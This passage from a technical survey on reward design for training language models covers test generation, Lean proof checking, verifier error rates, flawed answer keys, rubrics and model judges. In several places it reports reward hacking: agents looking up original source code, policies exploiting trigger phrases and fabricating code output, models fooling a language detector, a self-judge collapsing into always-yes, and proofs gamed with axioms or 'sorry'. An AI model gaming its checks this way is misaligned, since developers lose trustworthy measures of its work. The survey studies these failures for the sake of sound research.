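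Some rejections were for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which the tests didn't measure. Others were for patches that broke other code or didn't fix the issue, which more thorough tests might have caught. The grader seems to have rarely rejected valid patches. METR had maintainers review patches that the grader had rejected for 27 issues, and they found a valid patch for only one of those issues.

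The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the gap may be a different size now. The models also had only one try, while human contributors usually revise their work after a review, so METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The single try is still the relevant case for reward design, because a policy trained on these tests would have received the same reward for the patches that maintainers wanted and the ones they rejected.

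### How ProgramBench writes and screens its tests

A larger task needs far more tests than a developer could write by hand. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a working program and its documentation, but not its source code. The agent must write a new program that behaves the same way. The 200 tasks range from small command-line tools to FFmpeg, a widely used program for processing audio and video. The agent can choose any language and design, because the hidden tests only compare behavior.

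Another agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, writes the tests. It has access to the original source code and any existing tests. It runs the program on various inputs, records the results as tests, measures which source lines the tests run, and writes more tests for the rest. For example, one test for a compression tool compresses random data, changes one byte of the compressed file, and checks that the tool reports an error.

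Many tests written this way would prove very little, so a second program flags any that only confirm that the tested program finished without an error, accept either of two results, or look for a very short piece of text in the output. The agent then revises the flagged tests. Flagging and revision cut the share of tests that a dummy program could pass from 18.5% to 3.7%. Finally, the pipeline discards any test that a dummy program passes or that the original program doesn't pass every time.

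The result was 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per task. In a sample of 100 projects, these tests ran an average of 80% of the source lines, compared with 57% for the projects' own tests. The figures were closer, at 62% and 66%, for 12 projects that already had tests of the whole program's behavior. The median example shows why high coverage isn't enough, and a dummy program is easy to reject. *ChiProgramBench* (2026), a similar benchmark for circuit designs, uses a harder check that requires its tests to reject deliberately broken versions of the correct circuit. It also measures power, delay and area, which can differ between circuits that pass the same tests, but gives credit for them only after a design passes every test.

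Partial credit and all-or-nothing scoring give very different results on tasks this large. In the results Yang and colleagues published in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 passed an average of 51% of the tests per task, but no model passed every test on any task. They warn that the average doesn't reliably measure how much of a program works, since one failed test can point to a basic flaw. *ProgramBench Vetted*, a revised set of 50 tasks, removes duplicate tests because ten tests of one feature would give it ten times the credit of a feature tested once.

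Tests of behavior also can't show where the code came from. Yang and colleagues tested four models with internet access, and a panel of model judges flagged three of them for cheating on 20% to 36% of tasks, mostly by looking up the original source code. The judges often disagreed about what counted as cheating, so the benchmark blocks internet access entirely.

### Checking proofs

A proof can cover every possible input. Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. To use it as a verifier, a developer gives the policy a statement in Lean, the policy writes a proof, and the reward is 1 if Lean accepts the proof. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic, the definitions and the permitted assumptions. The developer doesn't need an answer key, and the policy gets no reward for a lucky guess without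 a valid proof.

If the policy proved that its median function returns the right number for every list, the proof would cover unsorted lists even if nobody had thought of them. But if the formal statement covered only sorted lists, the faulty program from the earlier example would also satisfy it, and Lean would accept the proof. Gupta and Joshi note that the kernel certifies the formal statement, not that the statement "encodes the intended problem".

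A formal statement can differ subtly from the problem it is meant to express. In ordinary arithmetic, if n − 5 = 0 then n = 5. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) stops at zero, so 3 − 5 also equals 0 and the same statement is false. A policy could never prove it, so the problem would be useless for training. A formalization error can also make a problem trivial. If the conditions contradict each other, for instance by requiring n to be both above 5 and below 3, any conclusion follows from them. The policy can then earn the full reward just by showing the contradiction.

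Both kinds of error occur in practice. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five Lean benchmarks and reported 4,833 possible faults, 398 of which they confirmed with mechanical proofs. The faults included empty statements and loopholes in the grading program, which raise scores, and unprovable statements, which lower them.

Developers also have to control what a proof may assume. Lean lets a user declare an axiom, a statement it accepts without proof, and a policy could declare the theorem itself as one. Lean also accepts "sorry" in place of a missing proof and produces only a warning. A grading program therefore has to list the axioms each proof depends on, which Lean can do automatically, and reject proofs that use any the developer hasn't allowed. It must also confirm that the policy proved the original statement, with its definitions unchanged.

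Someone who trusts the kernel only needs to examine the statement, the definitions behind it and the axioms, however long the proof is. This is much less reading than a conventional proof requires.

Most mathematics problems aren't written in Lean, so they have to be translated. Software can do this, but it makes mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that translated a model's answers into Lean and then tried to prove them. About 84.5% of the answers it accepted were correct. Most of the errors probably came from the translation, since Lean's kernel had checked the proofs. Researchers also used the system to train models without an answer key, rewarding the policy's most common answer only if the system confirmed it. These models did almost as well as models trained with the true answers.

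Showing that a statement is false can be simpler, because one counterexample is enough. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) gives each theorem its own program for checking proposed counterexamples. To test these programs, a researcher with graduate training in the subject independently judged 177 of the model's proposals, and found that 99 of the 101 accepted proposals were valid and 74 of the 76 rejected ones were invalid. The team used this audit in place of its earlier hand-written tests of the checking code because the audit examined decisions about answers the model had actually produced. A developer could audit an answer matcher or a set of unit tests in the same way, as long as the sample included both accepted and rejected attempts.

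## How much error in a reward training can tolerate

An inexact reward can still be useful. Answer matchers and unit tests both make mistakes, yet policies trained against them still improve. The damage depends partly on how often the mistakes happen, but much more on whether they follow a pattern the policy can learn.

### Random errors

Suppose a verifier marks wrong answers right at rate a and right answers wrong at rate b. Suppose also that these errors are random, so that nothing about an answer except its correctness affects them. If p is the chance that an attempt is correct, an attempt can earn the reward by being correct and accepted, with probability p(1 − b), or by being wrong and accepted anyway, with probability (1 − p)a. Adding the two gives

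expected recorded reward = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + (1 − a − b)p

The leading a doesn't affect the direction of training, because the group formula subtracts the mean. Training depends instead on the factor 1 − a − b, which statisticians call Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, and random errors shrink it. If a + b = 1, the verifier accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate and the signal disappears. Training favors wrong answers only if a + b exceeds 1.

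As an example of how much error this allows, suppose a hard problem has p = 0.02, a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, and 1,000 attempts are treated as one large group.

| | Attempts | Rewarded | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20 | 16 | +2.16 |
| Wrong | 980 | 98 | −0.04 |

Of the 114 rewarded attempts, 98 (86%) are wrong. Each rewarded attempt gets a push of +2.79, and each unrewarded one gets −0.36. Correct attempts still get a higher push on average because the verifier rewards 80% of them and only 10% of the wrong ones.

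The errors do slow training. With an exact reward, the average pushes would be +7.00 and −0.14, so the errors cut the gap between correct and wrong attempts from 7.14 to 2.20. The gap falls to 31% of its original size, rather than the 70% that the factor 1 − a − b alone would give, because wrongly rewarded attempts also raise the standard deviation, which the formula divides by. Small groups add another difficulty. With eight attempts per group, about 48% of groups would contain a rewarded attempt but no correct one. Each of these groups pushes the policy towards some wrong answer, and the effects cancel only over many groups.

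Real verifiers vary widely in how many wrong answers they miss. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, public tests for code missed 9–18% of wrong programs, close to the 10% in the example. A language model checking its own answers to olympiad problems missed 87–91% of the wrong ones. It rarely rejected correct answers, so its factor was still positive, but at most about 0.13.

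### Whether random errors only cost time

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived the same factor for the group formula and tested it on about 10,000 Python problems. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, and flipped the test results at random. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on its first try.

| Wrong programs accepted (a) | Right programs rejected (b) | 1 − a − b | Solved after training |
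|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The model improved clearly when the factor was positive, barely changed when it was zero, and lost almost all of the ability when it was negative. The two rows with a factor of 0.3 differ because of the standard deviation. At a success rate of 12.8%, the gap between the average pushes is 1.56 when all the errors are false rejections and 0.68 when they are all false acceptances. On hard problems, a verifier that is too strict is therefore usually better than one that is too lenient.

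Rad and colleagues argue that random errors slow training but don't change the accuracy the policy eventually reaches, as long as the factor is positive. Their experiments don't settle this, because the noisy runs were still behind when training ended after 1,410 steps. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested whether extra computing power could close the gap, using smaller Qwen models on school mathematics. The gap persisted, but the extra power went into more attempts per question rather than longer training.

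*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) found larger losses. According to Gupta and Joshi, random flips lowered its models' scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points. Those runs were of fixed length and penalized drift from the starting model. Rad and colleagues' own equations predict that flips lower final accuracy under such a penalty, because training settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and a weaker reward moves the policy less far. The "same fate" result therefore describes unlimited training without a penalty, while real runs can train for only a limited time.

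The harm also depends on whether errors affect whole groups of attempts or individual attempts. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short programming problems and sometimes inverted every test result for a whole group of attempts. With 20% of groups inverted, the average score stayed within 1 point of the 89.0% from exact tests, though the margin of error allows a loss of up to 2.9 points. Inverting the results of individual attempts did more harm even at a rate of 10%, lowering the best score from 90.0% to 86.4%. If every attempt in a group fails, the policy learns nothing from the group even when all the results are inverted, because the rewards are still equal, but inverting only one result creates a false difference in reward that the policy learns from.

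### Correcting for known error rates

A developer who knows a and b can invert the formula. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "backward" correction of this kind, which subtracts a from the recorded reward and divides the result by 1 − a − b. The corrected reward averages exactly 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. With the rates in the example, a recorded 1 becomes 1.29 and a recorded 0 becomes −0.14.

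Doing this just before applying the group formula would change nothing, because the formula removes any shift or rescaling that all the rewards share. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) describes Cai and colleagues' correction as effectively a change in the learning rate, which controls the size of each update.

Cai and colleagues also proposed a "forward" correction, which reweights the update and needs only b. A small language model estimates b during training by rechecking answers that the matching program rejected. Both corrections beat uncorrected training on mathematics, and the forward one worked better under heavy noise. However, both model the verifier's errors as random, with fixed rates.

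### Errors with a pattern

Suppose the 98 wrongly rewarded attempts in the example all contain the phrase "by symmetry", and no other attempts do. The error rates stay the same, but every attempt with the phrase gets +2.79, compared with an average of +2.16 for correct attempts, so training spreads the phrase faster than it spreads correct answers. As more wrong attempts contain the phrase, a rises above 0.1. Once almost every attempt earns the reward, the pushes disappear and learning stops.

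Egashira and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, to add long decimals, a task where a program can always compute the true answer. They deliberately added random and patterned errors to the verifier. Random errors and patterned rejections mostly delayed learning. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, OLMo learned to insert repeated words that made the language detector fail, and both still improved at arithmetic.

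Wrongly accepting answers that fit a pattern did lasting damage. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 64.3% in a run where the verifier accepted any answer containing "Certainly" and 0.6% in one where it accepted any answer containing "python", compared with 85.6% for an exact verifier. The first policy opened with "Certainly!" and then mostly worked through the sum properly. The second wrote imitation Python code and made up its output instead of doing the arithmetic. Across many such trigger phrases, the damage depended on how often the phrase appeared before training and whether attempts containing it tended to be right.

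The initial error rate did not predict the outcome well. When a verifier accepted answers within a certain distance of the true one, training leveled off early. Accepting near misses on only one side of the true answer halved the range of wrong answers it accepted but gave worse results, apparently because it taught the policy to guess consistently high or low. Using an exact verifier on one step in ten mostly fixed the runs that had leveled off, but preventing collapse required one on every second step.

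Models can also exploit a grader's errors deliberately, but error rates can rise even when the model has no such intent and uses no trigger phrase. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that had no answer key and caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. A developer who measures the error rates a and b only once, before training, may be relying on values that no longer hold.

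### Wrong answers in the key

A mistake in an answer key is also a patterned error, because the verifier repeats it on every attempt at that question. The verifier rejects every correct answer, so b = 1, and a is the share of wrong answers that match the key. The factor 1 − a − b therefore equals −a. If the key gives 12 for a problem whose answer is 15, and a fifth of the policy's wrong answers are 12, the factor is −0.2 and training teaches the policy to answer 12. If the policy never answers 12, all the rewards are zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* points out that a label affects training only if the policy can produce an attempt that matches it.

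Differences in the type of reward error explain much of the disagreement about how much noise is safe. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on the MATH-500 benchmark after training with the rewards for 40% of questions flipped, close to the 75.9% it reached with correct rewards. Flipping a question's rewards gives all its wrong answers the same reward, whereas a faulty answer key rewards one particular wrong answer every time.

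*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) examines the effect of wrong answer keys. Earlier researchers had reported that a model trained entirely on incorrect answers came within 5% of one trained on correct answers. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of these "incorrect" answers and found that eight were correct. After a fuller check, they removed 16.4% of the data and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769 problems. It scored 8.5 to 10 points lower on three sets of mathematics tests than when trained on correct answers. The loss grew steadily with the share of wrong answers, from about 1.5 points when 10% were wrong.

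The wrong answers were mistakes made by the same base model, so the policy matched them easily. Its average reward was 149% higher than with correct keys, and it explored fewer alternatives. Cai and colleagues' forward correction didn't help, even when Zhu and Kang supplied the true share of wrong answers. The correction assumes that errors are equally likely on every question, but here some questions had correct keys and others had keys that were always wrong.

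Training with random whole numbers as answer keys left the model below its starting point, which is harder to explain because such keys should rarely match any answer. Chance matches may be part of the reason, since a single rewarded attempt in a group of 16 gets an advantage of +3.87.

Zhu and Kang then tested the effect of human errors. They found and corrected errors in 372 of 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries. Five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original examples than on the corrected ones. A developer with a limited budget is likely to gain more from correcting the answer key than from adjusting the training formula.

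### Cheap and expensive judges

Model judges make errors that are partly systematic but more complex than a reaction to a trigger phrase. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) tested how good such a judge needs to be on medical, legal and financial questions. The judges scored answers against rubrics, or lists of weighted criteria. The team screened 52 models, chose 12 as training judges, and used them to train Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters. The team then used three leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, as references to check how often each training judge agreed with them and to score the trained policies.

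Judges that agreed more closely with the references didn't always train better policies. On the medical questions, GPT-oss 20B agreed more closely than Grok 4.20, but the policy trained with it scored 0.37, compared with 0.46 for the policy trained with Grok. One reason may be that a judge that scores all eight attempts too high by the same amount often disagrees with the references, but this error doesn't affect the training updates.

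Gemma 4 26B, an open model, came within 1 point of the best judge on average and achieved 95% of the available improvement. Grading 1,000 medical tasks with it cost $0.45, compared with $133.20 for Claude Opus 4.6. But the team picked it after seeing the results and did not train a policy with any of the reference judges. The study therefore shows that some cheap judges can match expensive ones, but not how much an exact reward would have added.

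Some judges left the policy worse than it was before training. LFM2 24B, which agreed least with the references, left the smallest policy well below its starting score. Qwen3 8B agreed with them much more, but it also worsened a policy trained from the same model. In their earlier programming study, Plesner and colleagues had seen similar behavior from a judge with 4 billion parameters, whose scores kept rising while the policy's true performance fell.

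### Whether the model already knows the task

Some models improve even when the reward contains no information about correctness. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mirage or Method?* that this happens when a model is already good at the task, which they measure by the chance that at least one of several attempts is correct. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with correct rewards, random rewards, rewards for incorrect answers, and rewards for format alone. The table gives percentage scores on MATH-500, SynLogic logic puzzles, and "Operation" puzzles, which define new arithmetic symbols.

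| Model and test | Before | Correct | Random | Incorrect | Format only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.5 | 57.0 | 55.3 |
| Llama, MATH-500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 26.8 | 26.4 | 31.5 |
| Qwen, SynLogic | 1.5 | 42.6 | 10.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Llama, SynLogic | 0.8 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Qwen, Operation | 27.2 | 82.4 | 53.6 | 60.8 | 37.2 |
| Llama, Operation | 60.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 | 70.0 | 68.8 |

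A random reward has a factor of zero, so Qwen's 16.7-point gain on MATH-500 can't have come from information about which answers were right. Wu and colleagues suggest that even a bad reward can activate skills the model already has. Rewarding format alone produced nearly the same gain. Zhu and Kang similarly found that their model did no better with incorrect answers than with a reward for format.

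Qwen may have seen the test questions in pretraining, but that can't fully explain its improvement. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 question, it reproduced the exact remainder 21.2% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama. However, neither model could complete any of the Operation puzzles this way, and both still improved on them with random and incorrect rewards.

A model's familiarity with a task only roughly predicts whether random or incorrect rewards will improve its score. Qwen gained 8.7 points from random rewards on SynLogic, which was largely unfamiliar to it. Incorrect rewards lowered both models' scores on a set of counterfactual puzzles that Wu and colleagues class as familiar. But correct rewards gave the best result in every row of the table, and on SynLogic only correct rewards improved both models' scores.

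A test of noise tolerance on a familiar task can therefore make a poor reward look adequate. Comparing that reward with one for format alone would show how much of the gain depends on checking the answers. The programming study with inverted groups has this weakness, because it kept an accurate penalty for badly formatted answers at every noise level. Plesner and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate better formatting from better programming.

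## Scoring open-ended answers with rubrics, model judges and reference answers

A program can score a solution to a mathematics problem or a bug fix, but not a literature review, a legal brief or a business strategy. For tasks like these, developers usually use a language model as the judge. The judge can score an attempt against a rubric or a reference answer (a known good one), compare two attempts, or score an attempt given only the question. Developers who have reference answers can also do without a judge by rewarding reasoning that makes the model being trained more likely to produce the reference answer.

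### Writing a rubric

A rubric replaces one broad judgement with several narrow ones. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) sort rubrics by how finely they divide up quality. The coarsest give one overall verdict, others score a few dimensions such as accuracy and clarity, and the finest consist of yes-or-no questions, so the judge only has to decide whether an answer meets each criterion, not how well.

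*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives four rules for writing criteria. The criteria should draw on expert knowledge, cover the main ways an answer can be good or bad, carry weights that reflect their importance, and make sense on their own. "Gives the right diagnosis" breaks the last rule because the judge would have to know the diagnosis to apply it, so a better criterion names the diagnosis.

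Few expert-written rubrics were available for training, so OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote rubrics for about 20,000 medical questions and its o3-mini wrote them for about 20,000 science questions. The models received a reference answer to each question and wrote an average of 7.5 criteria per question, labeling each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a common mistake).

The simplest way to turn the verdicts into a reward is a weighted average:

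reward = total weight of the criteria the answer meets ÷ total weight of all the criteria

Gunjal and colleagues set the weights at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. They worded the pitfalls so that an answer earns credit for avoiding the mistake. A rubric with a single criterion, "matches the known answer", would give the same reward of 1 or 0 as RLVR. Instead of scoring each criterion separately, the judge can see the whole rubric and give one overall score from 1 to 10.

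### A rubric applied to a medical answer

One question in the medical data is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. His base deficit, which measures how much base the blood lacks, is 40 milliequivalents (mEq) per liter. The usual formula gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because rapid correction can cause complications.

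The full rubric has seven criteria. The table scores three invented answers on four of them, one with each label. The last row shows the pushes from the group formula if these three answers are the whole group.

| Criterion and weight | Safe dose, no working | Full dose, with a warning | Full dose, no warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours (essential, 1.0) | Yes | No | No |
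| Shows how to calculate 780 mEq (important, 0.7) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Explains that the base deficit is severe (optional, 0.3) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mentions the risk of correcting too fast (pitfall, 0.9) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reward | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Push | +0.71 | +0.71 | −1.41 |

The second answer recommends five times the reference dose, but training reinforces it as strongly as the first. The instructions for writing the medical rubrics describe an answer as invalid if it misses an essential criterion. A weighted average can't enforce this, because credit for other criteria makes up for the missing one.

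A developer could give zero to any answer that fails an essential criterion. The rewards would then be 0.66, 0 and 0, and training would discourage both overdoses. But on a hard question, every attempt might fail an essential criterion, and the policy would learn nothing from the group. An overall score avoids this problem if the judge weights the overdose above everything else, but then nobody can see exactly how the judge arrived at the score.

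### What rubrics added in medicine and science

Gunjal and colleagues used these rubrics to train Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They tested the medical policies on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians, and the science policies on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The overall score did better than the weighted average. It led to relative improvements of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond over a judge that scored answers from 1 to 10 without a rubric. Applying the same four generic criteria, such as "the response is concise", to every question worked less well because these criteria missed what each question required.

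A second experiment separated the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. The team trained policies on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested them on 1,000 others.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's score from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| The same, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
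| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Using either a rubric or a reference answer added about 8 points, and using both added 12. A developer who already uses reference answers therefore gains about 4 points by also writing rubrics based on them.

Careful weighting seems to matter less than the range of criteria. In another set of runs, those with full rubrics scored 37.2%, those with only the essential criteria scored 34.9%, and those with full rubrics but no importance labels scored 38.8%. Removing the pitfall criteria made no difference, perhaps because models struggle to predict which mistakes another model will make. Rubrics also helped weaker judges more. Adding the rubric raised the trained policy's score from 22.0% to 26.7% with Qwen 7B as the judge, and from 25.3% to 27.9% with GPT-4o-mini.

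GPT-4o-mini supplied the training rewards and also graded the HealthBench answers. Some of the 31% gain on HealthBench may therefore come from the policy learning to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly, rather than better answers. GPQA-Diamond has an answer key, so its smaller gain of 7% is better evidence that the policy improved.

Rubrics are a good choice when experts can list what an answer to each question should contain, even though good answers will express it differently.

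### When splitting the judgement helps

*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) examined a benefit and a drawback of scoring criteria separately, using checklists, which are rubrics with equal weights. In one of its examples, a user asks for two mystery novels in a numbered list, with an author and a reason for each, ending with "Happy reading!" An answer that leaves out the authors meets four of the five requirements and earns 0.8. A reply that only expresses a preference for science fiction earns 0. A strict judge of the whole answer would give both 0, so the policy couldn't learn that the first is closer to meeting the request.

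Averaging a judge's verdicts on several criteria can make the reward less noisy. A single yes-or-no verdict can have a variance of up to 0.25. If the judge's errors on different criteria are independent, the average of K verdicts has a variance of at most 1/(4K), which is 0.05 for five criteria. Averaging helps less if the judge tends to make the same mistake on several criteria. A drawback is that an incomplete answer that meets four of the five criteria still earns 0.8, and adding more criteria doesn't necessarily fix this.

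Dash and colleagues tested the idea on instructions with requirements that a program can check, such as length and keywords, so they could compare the judge's verdicts with the program's. When GPT-OSS-20B judged whole answers, it accepted 48% of the correct ones and rejected 66% of the incorrect ones. The factor 1 − a − b, which measures how much signal remains after a verifier's errors, was 0.14. When the model judged single requirements, the factor was 0.59.

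They then trained Cohere's Command R7B on about 56,000 prompts, using checklists that DeepSeek-R1 wrote. Its score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, rose from 73.9% to 84.2% with checklist rewards and to 80.8% with whole-answer rewards. With the larger and stronger GPT-OSS-120B as judge, whole-answer rewards did slightly better, at 85.6% compared with 85.0% for checklists.

Checklist quality mattered more than the judge's remaining errors. After 200 training steps with GPT-OSS-20B, the score was 75.1% with checklists written by the untrained policy, 82.4% with DeepSeek-R1's checklists, and 85.9% with the true list of requirements. Replacing the judge with exact checks added only a further 1.3 points. Dash and colleagues point out that even a perfect judge can't reward the policy for meeting a requirement the checklist omits.

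IFEval grades answers with programs that were not used in the checklist rewards, so these gains can't come from answers that merely appeal to the judge. However, the experiment covers only requirements that a program could have scored, so it is weaker evidence about criteria such as "the argument is convincing".

### Comparing attempts in pairs

Since the group formula only compares rewards, a judge can compare attempts directly instead of scoring each one. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from Alibaba in which the judge writes a new rubric for each pair of attempts. The judge lists the important differences between them, then turns these into weighted criteria, following a fixed set of written principles. It gives a verdict on each criterion from −2 (much worse) to 2 (much better), and a program calculates the weighted average.

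This can break the tie between the two medical answers that earned 0.66. Both mention the risk of correcting too fast, so that criterion doesn't distinguish them. They differ mainly in the dose and the working. Suppose the judge gives the dose a weight of 5 and the working a weight of 1, and rates the safe answer against the other as +2 on dose and −1 on working. The safe answer then scores (5 × 2 − 1 × 1)/6 = +1.5.

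The system picks one attempt at random from each group of eight and compares the other seven with it, rather than making the 28 comparisons needed to cover every pair. It also adds or subtracts credit for requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit.

Writing good principles takes some human data. Jia and colleagues started with principles written by an expert and had a model search for better ones, keeping the edits that best matched people's choices on about 2,000 pairs. The revised principles raised the judge's accuracy on RewardBench v2, a benchmark of such choices, from 85.4% to 90.7%.

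The team tested the method by training the same in-house model with three kinds of reward. The model averaged 68.4 across five public benchmarks with a conventional reward model, 69.4 when the judge scored each answer separately against a rubric, and 71.3 with pairwise comparison. More than two thirds of pairwise comparison's 2.9-point gain over the reward model came from JudgeMark-v2, which tests how well a model judges creative writing. Without that benchmark, the average gain was about 1 point. The score on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding, fell by 1 point. The paper offers example responses as evidence that the model's own writing became more expressive, but the public benchmarks provide little support for this.

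Pairwise judging also takes a lot of compute. The judge ran on 128 GPUs, and scoring took 45% of each 48-minute training step. That much compute is easiest to justify where nobody can say in advance what a good answer should contain, as in fiction. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on a released model, describes a simpler version for tasks without checkable answers. Its judge compares each attempt with a fixed response and lowers the reward if the attempt is too long.

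### Judging against a reference answer

Many exam questions have a known answer, but a program can't reliably check responses against it. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined questions from school mathematics and from college subjects including medicine, law and economics. Only 60% of the mathematics problems and 45% of the college questions had a single number as the answer.

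Their judge sees the question, the reference answer and the last line of the attempt, and decides whether the two answers match. The reward can be the verdict, 1 or 0, or the probability the judge assigns to "yes". With the second option, a borderline match might get 0.6 and a clear match 0.99.

The team collected 160,000 verdicts from Qwen2.5-72B and trained a 7-billion-parameter model to reproduce them. They used this smaller judge to train Qwen2.5-7B, which initially answered 15.0% of the college questions correctly. Under one training algorithm, it reached 26.3% with a matching rule, 28.1% with the judge's verdicts and 30.0% with the judge's probabilities. Under another, verdicts and probabilities gave almost the same result, so probabilities aren't consistently better.

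Adding training questions widened the gap between the judge and the rule. As the number grew from 20,000 to 100,000, the score on college questions rose from 30.8% to 35.0% with the judge but fell from 26.2% to 16.9% with the rule. However, the rule was crude because it gave credit only if the attempt contained the reference text, and the reference answers in the mathematics test averaged between 34 and 54 words. A better rule might have done much better.

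Qwen2.5-72B supplied the verdicts used to train the judge and also graded the final tests. Su and colleagues compared Qwen's grades with GPT-4o's and found that they agreed closely, with a kappa above 0.86 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). The two models could still make the same mistakes. In the version published in 2026, they report that strong models given a reference answer also agree closely with human graders.

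Grading against a reference answer suits questions that have one correct answer but many ways to express it. It is less useful for a literature review or an essay, where a good one may reach different conclusions from the reference.

### Judges that reason before scoring

Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, trained a judge to work through the problem before scoring, whereas the judge in Su and colleagues' study answers immediately. They sampled solutions to difficult mathematics problems from the policy, Qwen3-1.7B, and had GPT-OSS-120B label each one right or wrong. The judge, Qwen3-32B, then wrote out its reasoning and gave a score. It received a reward of 1 if the score matched the label.

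The policy trained on 3,000 problems whose answers were too complex for a matching program to check, using this judge's scores as rewards. The table shows its average score on five mathematics competitions, which was 35.2% before training.

| Source of the reward | Without reference answers | With reference answers |
|---|---|---|
| Matching program | – | 35.7% |
| Best conventional reward model | 36.1% | – |
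| Qwen3-1.7B as judge | 38.8% | 40.7% |
| Qwen3-32B as judge | 41.9% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained as a judge | 43.4% | 43.2% |

Reference answers helped the small judge by about 2 points but didn't help the large ones. They gave the small judge information that the policy lacked, whereas the large judges were already more capable than the policy. A developer without reference answers can therefore still train a weak policy by using a much stronger judge, but no such judge exists when the policy is already the strongest model.

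The competition answers are numbers, so the 8-point gain doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. The evidence for open-ended requests is weaker. Qwen3-1.7B judged pairs of its own answers during training, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 graded the tests. The policy's win rate in creative writing rose from 6.9% to 14.7%, but a policy trained with a conventional reward model reached 15.8%. On difficult requests, the reasoning judge did better, with 8.5% against 6.0% for the best reward model.

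Aggarwal and colleagues also found that high agreement with people doesn't guarantee a useful reward. They tested verifiers on 168 answers that OpenAI's o3 and a matching program had graded differently. One small model trained to compare answers agreed with human graders on 82.7% of them, but using it as the reward lowered a policy's average score from 13.3% to 9.5%. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 95.2%, and training with it raised the score to 31.8%. The small verifier was more likely to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one, which may explain the lower score, since false acceptances do more damage on hard problems.

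### Models that judge themselves

The most convenient choice of judge is the policy itself, because this requires no second model. But if training updates the policy and the judge together, the model can raise its reward either by writing better answers or by becoming a more lenient judge. In the book example, if the judge accepted the answer without authors, the reward would rise from 0.8 to 1.0 for the same answer.

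When Dash and colleagues let Command R7B judge itself in this way, its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% over 400 steps while its measured reward rose. They call this "always-yes collapse". When they instead used a frozen copy of the original model as the judge, the score stayed at 73.8%. The original model was therefore too weak a judge to improve the policy, but the large drop came from letting training change the judge.

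Several additions kept the judge stricter. The team trained it on examples with known verdicts and on recent attempts where its repeated votes clearly favored yes or no. It voted up to eight times on each requirement and was penalized for "yes" votes on answers that had failed at least one requirement. The best version reached 77.0% on IFEval after 100 steps, a real but modest gain on an independent measure. The separate judges had taken the model to about 85%, although with 500 steps of training.

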